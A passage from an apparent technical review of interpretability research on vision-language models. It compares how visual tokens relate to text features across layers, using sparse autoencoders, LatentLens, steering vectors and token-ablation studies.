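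With this constraint, visual tokens matched the statistics of text from the first layer in all three language models. Training optimized for a low error, so this match alone is unsurprising. The matching rate is better evidence, because the loss doesn't use labels or depend on whether a feature suits the image. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the matching rate averaged over layers roughly tripled. It was 0.63 on images like those in training and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings, clip-art pictures and infographics, so the mapping the projector learned was not limited to photographs. Steering experiments in the same paper also support the labels.

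Kravets and colleagues chose five layers as a compromise. Constraining more layers raised the matching rate up to a point, but constraining all 26 lowered it again in the last layers. Of the options they tried with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, constraining the first five layers kept benchmark scores closest to those of ordinary training.

The table shows scores without and with the constraint for two of the encoders, and higher scores are better throughout. POPE tests for hallucination with questions about whether particular objects are in the image.

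| Language model | Encoder | MME perception | GQA (%) | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 994 → 943 | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 942 → 881 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 1,198 → 1,042 | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 1,171 → 1,086 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CLIP | 996 → 1,062 | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 |
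| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 1,015 → 1,175 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 |

With the constraint, the Gemma models mostly lose some accuracy, but LLaMA improves. Ordinary training had left LLaMA's visual tokens furthest from text. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as a regularizer for some larger models, but Gemma-2-9B is slightly larger than LLaMA-3.1-8B and doesn't benefit in the same way. The gains may instead come from repairing projectors that had trained poorly.

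VISTA weakens the claim of a fundamental misalignment by showing that a single matrix can turn an encoder's output into vectors that fit the text features of the earliest layers, with little or no loss of accuracy in some combinations. Ordinary training just doesn't produce such vectors. VISTA doesn't show what the visual tokens of an ordinary VLM represent in those layers, because it replaces them with different ones.

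### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

LatentLens, a method by Krojer and colleagues, compares visual tokens with words in context and needs no SAE. They took words from image descriptions in Visual Genome and stored the language model's vectors for these words at eight layers, keeping up to 20 contexts per vocabulary entry. For any visual token, they searched all the stored vectors for the five with the highest cosine similarity. These neighbors can come from any of the eight layers, regardless of the visual token's own layer. For one patch on a church tower, a close neighbor was the word "clocks" in a description of a large tower with clocks.

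The comparison of LatentLens with two older methods covered 15 VLMs. Nine had frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, each with three encoders), and six were publicly available models. The table shows each method's average over all 15 and its pattern across layers in the nine with frozen language models.

| Method | Compares a visual token with | Readable tokens | Pattern across layers |
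|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The output vectors for the vocabulary | 24% | Below 25% early, 60–80% late with OLMo |
| Embedding lens | The starting vectors for the vocabulary | 32% | 34–62% with OLMo, below 20% with Qwen2 |
| LatentLens | Vectors for words inside descriptions | 68% | 60–85% at almost every layer |

The logit lens shows the same late rise that Venhoff and colleagues found with SAEs, but LatentLens shows no such rise in the same visual tokens, so for the logit lens, at least, the rise comes from the method. Krojer and colleagues also tried the Tuned Lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. It did slightly better than the plain logit lens in one of four models and worse in the other three. In the model that combines OLMo and CLIP, the share of readable tokens dropped from 34% to 25%.

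Random matches explain a small part of LatentLens's results. Its reference set consists of image descriptions, and a random phrase about a white shirt or a green tree has a fair chance of fitting some photo, whereas a random vocabulary entry may be a fragment of code. A check during training gives a rough estimate of this effect. After only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, LatentLens made about 12% of visual tokens readable in the OLMo and CLIP model, compared with 71% by the end of training.

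After 1,000 training steps, 67% of the tokens were readable at the first two layers studied, compared with 17% at the later ones. By step 6,000, both figures were about 75%. In this model, readable content appeared at the input first, so the language model's later layers can't have created it.

The judge's standard was lenient enough that a color or a material counted as a match. Across ten of the models, about 65% of the matching words named something visible in the marked region, 19% a related concept, and 16% something elsewhere in the image.

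Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter test in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. They took visual tokens inside the box that annotators had drawn around an object and checked whether the object's annotated name was among the five words whose starting vectors were closest to the token. It was for about 2% of the tokens at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. The two papers don't contradict each other, because a zebra token that matches "striped" or "fur" would fail this test. But the 68% doesn't mean that two-thirds of visual tokens name the object they show.

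The results also vary between models. LatentLens made 86% of tokens readable in Molmo-7B-D and 78% in Molmo-72B, which is ten times larger. The figure was 55–62% in Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Size alone can't explain the lowest scores, since Molmo-72B is larger than both of those models. Krojer and colleagues do not determine the cause.

They also changed the training of the OLMo and CLIP model to see what the result depends on. The share of readable tokens barely changed when they replaced the three-layer projector with a single matrix (−0.2 percentage points) or trained on one-sentence captions (−2.5 points). It rose by 5.5 points when they let the language model's weights change. It fell by 34 points when they trained the model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, and the tokens that remained readable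 matched a few generic words, such as "upper" and "background". The readable content thus comes from training the projector to produce descriptions, not just from connecting an encoder to a language model.

### Early visual tokens resemble later text

LatentLens stores text vectors from eight layers, so it can show which depth of text a visual token resembles most. The nearest neighbors of visual tokens at the input usually came from the middle of the network, often from layer 8 or 16 of models with 28 or 32 layers, rather than from the input layer as one would expect. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and SigLIP, most neighbors of the input tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, visual tokens from every layer had their nearest neighbors in layer 16. These depths are approximate because the database has no layers between 8 and 16 or between 16 and 24.

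The model takes several layers to compute what a word means in its sentence, whereas a visual token already carries context from the image encoder. A visual token therefore plausibly resembles a word in context more than an isolated word. All six publicly available models showed the leap too. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the leap reached only layer 4.

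The language model also changes visual tokens more slowly than text tokens. In the models whose language model was frozen, the cosine similarity between a visual token and its own input vector often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers. For text tokens, it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in six models. The geometry of the image tokens stabilizes early, while text tokens continue to change.

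Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, trace this slowness to the length of the visual tokens' vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, the average visual token leaving the projector has a length of about 40, compared with 1.08 for the starting vector of a word. Each layer in such models rescales its input to a standard size before computing an update, so the update is about equally large for both kinds of token. An update of length 1, added at a right angle, turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees.

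Fan and colleagues tested how much the early layers matter by retraining LLaVA-1.5 so that the visual tokens skipped them. When the tokens entered at layer 5, the average benchmark score was 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the normal model. When they entered at layer 10, it fell to 51.3. Visual tokens therefore don't need the early layers. This fits the Mid-Layer Leap but doesn't prove it, because retraining could also have adapted the tokens to entering at a later layer.

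The two groups disagree about whether the length is useful. Fan and colleagues shrank the visual token vectors in an already trained model to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed the visual tokens about as much as text tokens, but the model understood images less well. They concluded that long vectors help visual tokens bypass unnecessary processing. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with a normalization step after the projector, which improved results on both image and text benchmarks. The results probably differ because a model trained with long vectors comes to depend on them, but can learn to use short ones if it is trained with them.

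### Do the results conflict?

Venhoff and colleagues found that visual tokens fit text features only from layer 18, while Krojer and colleagues found readable tokens at every layer. The results differ partly because the studies measure matches differently. Venhoff's matching rate counts images and looks at three features per image, while Krojer's counts randomly chosen tokens and accepts any of five words. The reconstruction error and active fraction in the early layers also need explaining, and there are at least three possible explanations.

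The Mid-Layer Leap suggests that depth is responsible for the poor fit. An SAE trained on text at layer 2 learns a dictionary for text at that layer. If the visual tokens at layer 2 resemble text from layer 8 or 16, this dictionary may reconstruct them badly even though they are close to language. This is an inference that none of these studies tests. Gemma Scope has SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, so one could test it by running the input visual tokens through each layer's SAE and checking whether the reconstruction error falls and the labels begin to fit at some middle layer. Early text tokens would have to go through the same SAEs as a control.

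Depth probably can't fully explain the mismatch between visual tokens and text SAEs. If early visual tokens resemble text from a quarter to halfway through the network and change little before those layers, the SAEs there should already fit them. In Gemma-2-2B this would be roughly layers 7 to 13, but the measures converged only around layer 18. The LLaMA results are even harder to explain by depth. LatentLens made 62–77% of visual tokens readable in two of the models built on LLaMA3-8B, but the text SAEs didn't fit at any layer of the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B.

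The length of the visual tokens could explain these cases better. Squared error grows with the square of the vector's length, so if an SAE misses the same proportion of a text token and of a visual token 37 times as long, as in LLaVA-1.5, the error for the visual token is about 1,400 times as large. Length can also raise the active fraction by switching on weakly matching features that an SAE's offsets normally keep at zero. A feature with an offset of −0.5 and a dot product of 0.05 with a text token stays off. For a vector in the same direction but 37 times as long, the dot product is 1.85 and the feature switches on. Cosine similarity, which LatentLens uses, ignores length.

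Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine of their frozen models, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Visual tokens in the LLaMA3 and Qwen2 models were about 100 times as long as those in the OLMo models, and some had lengths above 100,000. If the visual tokens in the LLaMA models that Kravets and colleagues trained are similarly long, that would help explain why they never fitted. Krojer and colleagues did not measure token lengths in Gemma 2. Dividing each error by the squared length of the vector, or rescaling the visual tokens before applying the SAE, would show how much length contributes to the error.

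Length probably affects the matching rate less, because the order of the strongest features depends mainly on the vector's direction. The low early matching rate in Gemma is therefore the best evidence that visual tokens also differ in direction from text at the same layer. Length may still explain part of VISTA's success. Shorter vectors have smaller squared errors, so training with the constraint probably shortens the visual tokens, and the gains in LLaMA could have the same cause as those Li and colleagues obtained by normalizing.

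Another possibility is that all visual tokens share a constant offset. This idea comes from *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, in which Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) directly dispute the late alignment and describe reconstruction error and sparsity as proxies. They used Gemma 3 4B, a newer VLM with 34 layers. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the model's vector at a given layer and subtracted the average over 100 other words. Then they adjusted the pixels of a plain gray image until its vector at that layer, minus the vector for the original gray image, pointed in the same direction as the word's. GPT-5 had no part in the optimization, so if it could recognize Jupiter in the result, the word's vector must have matched visual information at that layer.

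At layer 1, GPT-5 recognized more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It failed to recognize famous people and nationalities at nearly every layer. The questions named the category, such as "What animal is in the image?". Without that hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals. Some of the images contained the written word instead of a picture, and Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. On the other hand, a failure may only mean that the optimization got stuck, so the method can't rule out alignment where it finds none.

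In Gemma 3, recognition fell to almost zero for most categories at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. In another VLM, InternVL3-8B, recognition of animals stayed high in the middle layers. The drop therefore seems specific to Gemma 3 and this method, and one model isn't enough to establish a general depth profile.

Wybitul and colleagues subtracted an average from the word vectors and another from the visual tokens, which removed what all words share and what all visual tokens share. A text SAE receives the whole vector, including the shared part. If each visual token combines a large shared part that is unlike anything in text with a smaller part that resembles the right words, the SAE would reconstruct it poorly while the image synthesis would still succeed. Subtracting the average visual token before applying the SAE would test this. Differences in training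 may also matter, because Gemma 3's language model was trained on images and the Gemma 2 model in the earlier experiment was not.

The averages also mix tokens that carry information about the image with tokens that don't. Fan and colleagues sorted the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 into clusters and found that about 40% were nearly the same for every image. Removing the largest such group, about 30% of all tokens, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Venhoff and colleagues averaged over all visual tokens, so the uninformative ones could contribute much of the early error. Separate error curves for the two kinds of token would show whether they do.

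Even the early matches are only partial. In some of Krojer and colleagues' models, the similarities between layer-16 visual tokens and their closest text neighbors peaked at both 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that larger models won't change this because the mismatch lies in the data. Their claim contradicts a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that separately trained models converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. It's compatible with LatentLens, where a single matrix was enough to make most tokens readable, because finding a fitting word among the nearest neighbors is a much weaker requirement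 than matching all the relations between concepts across the two spaces.

### What late recognition costs

The depth at which a VLM recognizes something affects how well it can use the facts stored in its language model. Language models recall facts partly through MLPs in their early layers, which act on the tokens of a name. When a photo replaces the name, the model must first recognize the subject. If it does so only in the middle layers, the early MLPs have already run without that information.

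*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 VLMs with their language models on questions about things in photos, such as the country in which a glacier lies. The researchers counted only questions where the VLM had correctly identified the thing in the photo, and they gave the language model the thing's name in text. Eleven of the 14 VLMs answered less accurately than their language models. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 19% right and its language model got 30%, while Gemma-3-12B and its language model both got 40%.

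They then trained linear probes at every layer to identify the object in the photo. In three LLaVA-style models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on images, accuracy was high throughout, so late recognition isn't a fixed property of VLMs.

An intervention supports the link to factual recall. Venhoff and colleagues took questions that only the language model had answered correctly and copied the outputs of its early MLPs, computed from the written name, into the LLaVA-style models. This recovered 35% of the lost performance on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions.

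The probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B were a stricter test than LatentLens, which made more than half of its visual tokens readable on average, so the two results need not conflict. The probes were tested on identifying one of 50 kinds of object, whereas any word that fits counts as a match in LatentLens. Visual tokens on a photo of a glacier might match "white", "ice" or "mountain" from the first layer without the model having identified the glacier. The model would need to identify it to retrieve the facts stored under the glacier's name.

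## Do images and words share features inside the language model?

A text SAE can describe a visual token only with features learned from text, so it can't show what else the token represents. Researchers have therefore also trained SAEs on a VLM's visual and text tokens together, which lets them count the features that both kinds of token share. Published figures range from about 5% to 25%, partly because studies define "shared" differently.

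One feature may fire on photos of zebras and another on the word "zebra". They share a label if a person would describe both sets of inputs in the same way. They share a direction if their vectors point the same way, and in the strictest case they are a single dictionary entry. They share a causal effect if adding either feature's direction to the visual tokens changes the model's answer in the same way. None of these guarantees the others. Features with the same label can point in different directions, one dictionary entry can fire on unrelated images and words, and a token can contain a direction that the model never uses.

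### Separate features in CLIP's joint space

CLIP's training pulls the vector for a photo toward the vector for its caption, so one might expect many of its features to fire on both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found the opposite. They trained SAEs on the output vectors of CLIP, two similar models (SigLIP and SigLIP2) and AIMv2, which is trained to generate its outputs piece by piece. For each feature they calculated a modality score:

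modality score = mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on texts)

A score of 1 means the feature fires only on images, and 0 means it fires only on text. In all four models, nearly every feature fired almost exclusively on images or almost exclusively on text.

Yet many of these features point almost at right angles to the directions that distinguish images from texts, so their directions mostly represent something other than modality. To see how this can happen, suppose the first coordinate stands for "zebra" and the second is positive for images and negative for texts. A zebra photo is (1, 0.2) and the word "zebra" is (1, −0.2). An SAE could describe the photo with a "zebra" feature and an "image" feature, but a single feature in the direction of (1, 0.2) describes it more sparsely. Training therefore favors one feature for zebra photos and another for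 the word. If the SAE keeps only the strongest feature, each fires on only one modality, although the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.92.

Papadimitriou and colleagues use a bridge score to find such pairs:

bridge score of features i and j = average of (zᵢ on the image × zⱼ on its caption) × cosine similarity of their directions

The average covers matching image-caption pairs. The score is high only if the two features tend to be active for the same pairs and point in similar directions. A feature for zebra photos and one for the word "grass" might often be active together, but they would score low if their directions differed. The score doesn't show whether either feature affects CLIP's output.

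Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether a new training run finds the same features. They trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on SigLIP2, starting from different random values, and paired up the features of every two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. The average similarity was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. Retraining therefore reproduces the common features but mostly not the rare ones. Changing the proportion of images and texts in the training data also changed the number of image and text features, so these counts partly reflect what the SAE was trained on. The most active features stayed similar.

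### One dictionary for visual and text tokens

Visual and text tokens pass through the same layers of the language model. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a mixture of both token types at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT 7B's 32-layer language model. The tokens came from 1.2 million captioned images. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, of which about five are active for the average token.

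To check how much information the SAEs preserve, Rajaram and colleagues replaced the visual tokens with the SAEs' reconstructions. The model lost only a little accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks. When they replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy fell to near chance and the answers stopped making sense. Rajaram and colleagues suspect that the SAEs' training data, mostly captions with simple instructions, differed too much from the benchmarks' multiple-choice questions. The SAEs may be missing many text features, including some that the model also uses for images.

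Expert raters then separately described the images and the texts that activated each randomly chosen feature to different degrees. They counted a feature as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The shares of multimodal features and neurons both rose with depth. The sample had at most 25 SAE features per layer, so a measured share of 50% would have a standard error of at least 10 percentage points. The raters also found SAE features only slightly more interpretable than neurons.

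A larger, automated count in another model shows no such rise. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* applies SAEs to layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One model described the image regions that activated each feature. A second model summarized these descriptions and the texts separately, then judged whether the two summaries agreed. The study compares ordinary SAEs with a structured type, whose training groups neighboring, related patches into regions. This training penalizes features that spread over several regions and regions that activate many features.

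In the table, "both" is the share of describable features that have both an image summary and a text summary. "Agree" is the share of those features whose two summaries match, and "overall" is "both" multiplied by "agree".

| Layer | Ordinary: both | Agree | Overall | Structured: both | Agree | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% | 72% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% | 48% | 37% | 18% |
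| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 55% | 32% | 18% |

Unlike in CLIP, most features in the ordinary SAEs respond to both images and text, but fewer than a third of those have the same meaning in both. For example, one feature of the structured SAE fires on the faces of pugs in images and on the word "umpire" in text. Another fires on city skylines in images and on descriptions of Pomeranian dogs in text. Some of these mismatches may be side effects of the SAE's design, since the ordinary SAE has to activate 256 features for every token, even when fewer are relevant.

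The structured SAE has a higher rate of agreement at every layer, which the paper presents as an improvement. However, far fewer of its features respond to both modalities, so the overall share of matching features falls at three of the four layers. At layer 10, the new penalties lower the share of features that respond to both from 77% to 48%, even though they apply only to image patches and leave Qwen itself unchanged. Such counts therefore depend on the SAE as well as on the model.

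### How the labeling method changes the count

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) report a much smaller share in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. They examined the first 5,000 of about 131,000 features in an SAE on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, they took the five images and the five texts with the highest average activation. A larger VLM, LLaVA-72B, then proposed one description for the images and one for the texts. They counted a feature as multimodal if two other models, CLIP and ALIGN, both gave the descriptions a cosine similarity above 0.8.

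This procedure labeled 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 (about 5%) as multimodal. The multimodal count depends heavily on the threshold. Only 249 features had two descriptions, and 223 of them would count as multimodal at a threshold of 0.7, but only 23 at 0.9. A feature whose two descriptions differ goes into the visual or the textual group, depending on which description fits its data better, so those groups also contain features that respond to both modalities.

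The Qwen study used a more lenient standard, accepting any positive agreement score, but this can't explain why Lanza and colleagues found two descriptions for so few features in the first place. The labeling method probably explains part of that difference. Lanza and colleagues asked a VLM to name what several masked images had in common in a single step, and 42% of the features they examined ended up without a label. In the Qwen study, a similar one-step method labeled only 66% of the features at layer 5, whereas describing each image first and then summarizing the descriptions labeled 99%. For a feature that fires on Big Ben, the one-step method found no common characteristic, although all the images showed a tall clock tower.

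Lanza and colleagues also gave the labeling model the question and answer paired with each image, and the image paired with each text. This improved the visual descriptions. According to CLIP, 45% of them fitted their own images better than any other description did, compared with 15% for an earlier method. But the extra context could also make a feature's image and text descriptions more alike, which would inflate the multimodal count.

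Whether two labels match also depends on how specific they are. "Pug" and "Pomeranian" are different breeds, but both are dogs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, designed an SAE that learns specific and broad features together. One SAE reconstructs the model's activations as usual. A second SAE takes the feature directions of the first as its inputs and reconstructs each from a few broader directions. This is possible because a feature direction has as many coordinates as an activation vector. Training minimizes the losses of both SAEs at once:

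loss = loss on the activations + α × average loss on the feature directions

The constant α sets how much the second SAE influences the first. In the published examples, features for trucks and jeeps fall under a broader feature for vehicles, and features for pinwheels and waterwheels fall under one for rotating structures.

Zhao and colleagues scored these groups by averaging the image vectors for each specific feature, weighted by activation, and comparing the averages within each group by cosine similarity. On ImageNet photos, the average score was 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.75 for a Matryoshka SAE. High scores are hard to interpret, though, because two features that each fire on a wide mixture of images would have similar averages even if neither had a clear meaning.

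A steering test gives better evidence that the groups are useful. In Qwen3-VL, strengthening every feature in a group made the model mention the concept in 71% of cases, compared with 60% for the best single feature and 11% without steering. Weakening the group removed the concept in 40% of cases, versus 34% for the single feature. But for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, the SAEs were in the image encoder, so only the LLaVA results come from the language model. Zhao and colleagues also used only images to judge the features. Nobody has yet used this design to test whether a feature for zebra photos and a feature for the word "zebra" fall under the same broader feature.

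Another apparent case of sharing comes from Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained an SAE on the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and compared its most active features in two tasks: answering a question such as "What is a clock?" without an image, and describing a photo of a clock without being given the word. For nearly all the classes they examined, the most active 1% of features overlapped substantially between the two tasks.

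But Olson and colleagues took the features for the photo from the model's written response, not from its visual tokens. The overlap shows that LLaVA uses similar features when it writes about clocks, whether a photo or a question prompted it. By the time LLaVA writes its response, information from the photo has already reached the text positions, so the comparison can't show whether the visual tokens share those features.

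Olson and colleagues also trained one SAE on the projector's output and another on layer 6, and compared which patches activated their features. The main active regions were the same in both, but some additional patches were active at layer 6. This suggests that visual information persists at its original positions through the early layers. It's weaker evidence that the features themselves persist, because the two SAEs have separate dictionaries. The researchers describe both findings as preliminary and qualitative.

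### Steering visual tokens with images and words

To find out whether image and text directions have the same effect, researchers have to change the visual tokens and observe the model's answer. Rajaram and colleagues did this with pairs of ImageNet classes. To steer from hay to pizza, for example, they averaged the visual tokens of many pizza photos at one layer, then subtracted the corresponding average for hay photos. They added this vector, at varying strengths, to every visual token of a hay photo at the same layer.

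GPT-4o-mini rated how far each answer had moved toward the target class and how coherent it was, and its ratings agreed well with those of human workers. The image-derived vectors changed the captions in predictable ways. As the steering strength increased, one caption changed from describing a live chicken to a roast chicken and then a pizza. When a photo of hay bales on a farm was steered toward pizza, the caption described a picnic, so the model kept the outdoor setting. Linear probes had already shown that the class could be read from the average visual token, and steering showed that the model can also use a direction that represents the class.

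Rajaram and colleagues then tried two kinds of vector derived from text. The first was the difference between the two class names' vectors in the model's output matrix, which the logit lens uses. To get the second, they passed the class names through the language model and took the difference between the resulting vectors at the layer they wanted to steer. Neither worked better than a random vector. At least for these classes and methods, the image and text directions don't have the same effect on visual tokens.

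This is compatible with LatentLens finding readable words in most visual tokens, because a word can be a visual token's nearest neighbor without pointing in nearly the same direction. Suppose the text direction for "pizza" has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the image direction. The text vector would need a length of 3.3 to push a token as far toward pizza as an image vector of length 1 does. It would also push the token 3.2 units in unrelated directions, which could easily ruin the caption.

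Rajaram and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that text features appear in visual tokens mainly in later layers, when the model no longer uses those tokens to write captions. The choice of text vectors may matter too. Theirs came from isolated class names at the same layer, whereas LatentLens found that early visual tokens resemble later-layer representations of words in context. Steering an early layer with text vectors from a later one would test this.

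*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more positive result with vectors from words in context. Each vector comes from a small set of sentences that express a visual concept, with one word marked in each. The concepts cover spatial relations, counting, attributes and objects. The study extracts the vectors in three ways, one of which uses text SAEs. Helping a model attend to spatial relations is an easier goal than making it see pizza instead of hay, so the two results don't conflict. But the failure of isolated class names doesn't rule out that other text directions can influence how a VLM processes images.

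Steering with image-derived vectors worked best in the early and middle layers. Rajaram and colleagues set all the visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time to test whether the model still needs them later. In the early layers this ruined the captions, but after layer 12 it barely affected their coherence. They concluded that the visual information has moved to the text tokens by then.

However, the coherence score doesn't measure accuracy, so a caption that described a zebra photo as a dog on a beach could still get full marks. The experiment shows that the model can write fluently without the late visual tokens, but not whether the captions lost correct details. The weaker effect of steering in later layers supports the researchers' conclusion somewhat better. But they compared steering vectors of the same size, and the residual stream usually grows in magnitude with depth, so adding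 the same vector changes its direction less in later layers.

The raters found more multimodal features in the deeper layers, where changing the visual tokens seems to matter least. If so, a late feature could fire on both zebra photos and the word "zebra", with the same label for both, and still have little effect on the answer through the visual tokens.

Rajaram and colleagues also searched for a small set of SAE features whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as a steering vector that works on images. About 20 features were enough to reproduce most of the vector's effect. Features with positive weights fired on images of the target class, and those with negative weights fired on images of the original class. Random vectors were much harder to approximate, and neurons approximated the steering vector less well than SAE features did. Because the search fitted the weights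 to the steering vector, the result shows only that SAE features can express this direction. The model itself may not combine these 20 features when it processes an image of a pizza.

The features were less helpful for adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had altered slightly to make the model name a different class. The alterations usually changed hundreds of features in the visual tokens, and those that changed most seemed unrelated to either class. An altered image can therefore change the model's answer without clearly activating the features for the new class. These cases were hard to study because the alterations often failed when the researchers changed the prompt.

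### What visual training changes

Comparing a language model before and after training on images can show which text features that training altered. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this for three VLMs built on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B. They continued training a text SAE for each language model on the VLM's activations for 50,000 image-question pairs. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could compare its direction before and after this further training.

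MMDiff trains only on text tokens, which come after the image and can receive information from it, so it mostly shows how images affect the representations at text positions. Training on visual tokens rotated the early-layer features much more, which the researchers attribute to the gap between the projector's outputs and text vectors.

Batra and colleagues call a feature adapted if it responds to visual input and its direction is among the 25% that changed most. About 5% of features were adapted in the Llama model, 20% in the Gemma model and 13% in the Qwen model. These figures don't measure how much visual training changed each model, because the cutoff always selects 25% of features, however large the changes are. The definition also excludes text features that the VLM uses for images without changing their direction, which would be the clearest cases of sharing.

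To find features for spatial relations, the researchers selected adapted features that fired much more often on spatial questions than on general ones. They kept only those that still fired when a neutral instruction replaced the question, which rules out features that merely respond to words such as "left". Then they removed each feature's direction v from the vector y at every text position and every layer:

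y ← y − (y · v)v

Among the features with the largest effects, removal lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations by 10 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points, and removing random features lowered accuracy on the spatial task by only 0.5 points. Each feature was tested on the kind of question that activated it most, so these results apply to selected questions, not to spatial reasoning as a whole.

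The same approach worked for other abilities in PaliGemma 2, the VLM built on Gemma. Removing five features for reading text in images lowered accuracy by 17 points on average in the test categories for that ability. Removing a feature tied to one type of unsafe request reduced the success rate of such requests by 18 to 28 points. In a separate check, changing the image but not the text lowered the average activation of the selected features. So directions that began as text features can carry image information at text positions, and the model uses that information.

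Starting from a text SAE affected the results. When Batra and colleagues instead trained an SAE from random initial values on the Llama model's activations, its ten highest-ranked spatial features fired on every test example, and removing them had almost no effect. When features in PaliGemma 2 were selected without requiring that they be adapted, removing them reduced spatial accuracy but also lowered general accuracy by about 25 points.

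Batra and colleagues also asked when the spatial features became important. They removed the same ten directions from PaliGemma 2 before and after its final round of training on instructions. This lowered spatial accuracy by an average of 3 points before that training and 12 points after it. For the feature linked to "right side of", the loss rose from 2 points to 31. They conclude that the model mostly acquired these features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model.

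The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The earlier version of PaliGemma 2 had already trained on images, so it can't stand in for the original language model. The researchers also chose features that worked in the final version, which favors larger effects there. If the earlier version was worse at answering yes-or-no questions, it also had less accuracy to lose. The result does show that the model came to depend more on these directions during its last stage of training, even where the directions already existed.

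## Do the features of an object stay at the patches that show it?

An object's features don't have to stay at the patches that show it, because patches exchange information inside the image encoder. So even if a heat map shows a "zebra" feature active on the zebra, the model may not store its information about the animal there. Experiments that remove visual tokens suggest that most of the information stays near the object, but the strongest feature activations often appear somewhere else.

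### Removing the tokens over an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They removed visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5 just before the tokens entered the language model. Their photos came from COCO, a large collection with annotated objects, and each showed a small target object exactly once. Because a model can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, they kept only the 4,318 photos where the model failed to recognize the target after they covered it with noise.

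To ablate a token, they replaced it with the average visual token from 50,000 other images. They then asked the model to describe the photo or to say whether the target was in it. For another 100 photos, they wrote open questions, such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens removed | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
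|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Highest gradient | 20 | 33 | 21 | 18 |
| Highest gradient | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Removing 40 of the highest-gradient tokens, which an attribution method ranked as most important for the answer "yes", did less damage than removing the 33.4 tokens on and next to the object, so the information is concentrated in that region. But some of it lies outside the object's outline. Two-thirds of the descriptions still mentioned the object when only its own tokens were removed.

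The original percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions may come from only about 40 photos, since all of them are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41. If so, 72% and 49% represent 28 and 19 photos. The percentages for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, fit a sample of several hundred and follow the same order. Its descriptions lost the object in 83% of cases after removal of the object's tokens and adjacent ones, 61% after removal of 40 high-gradient tokens, and 9% after removal of 40 random tokens.

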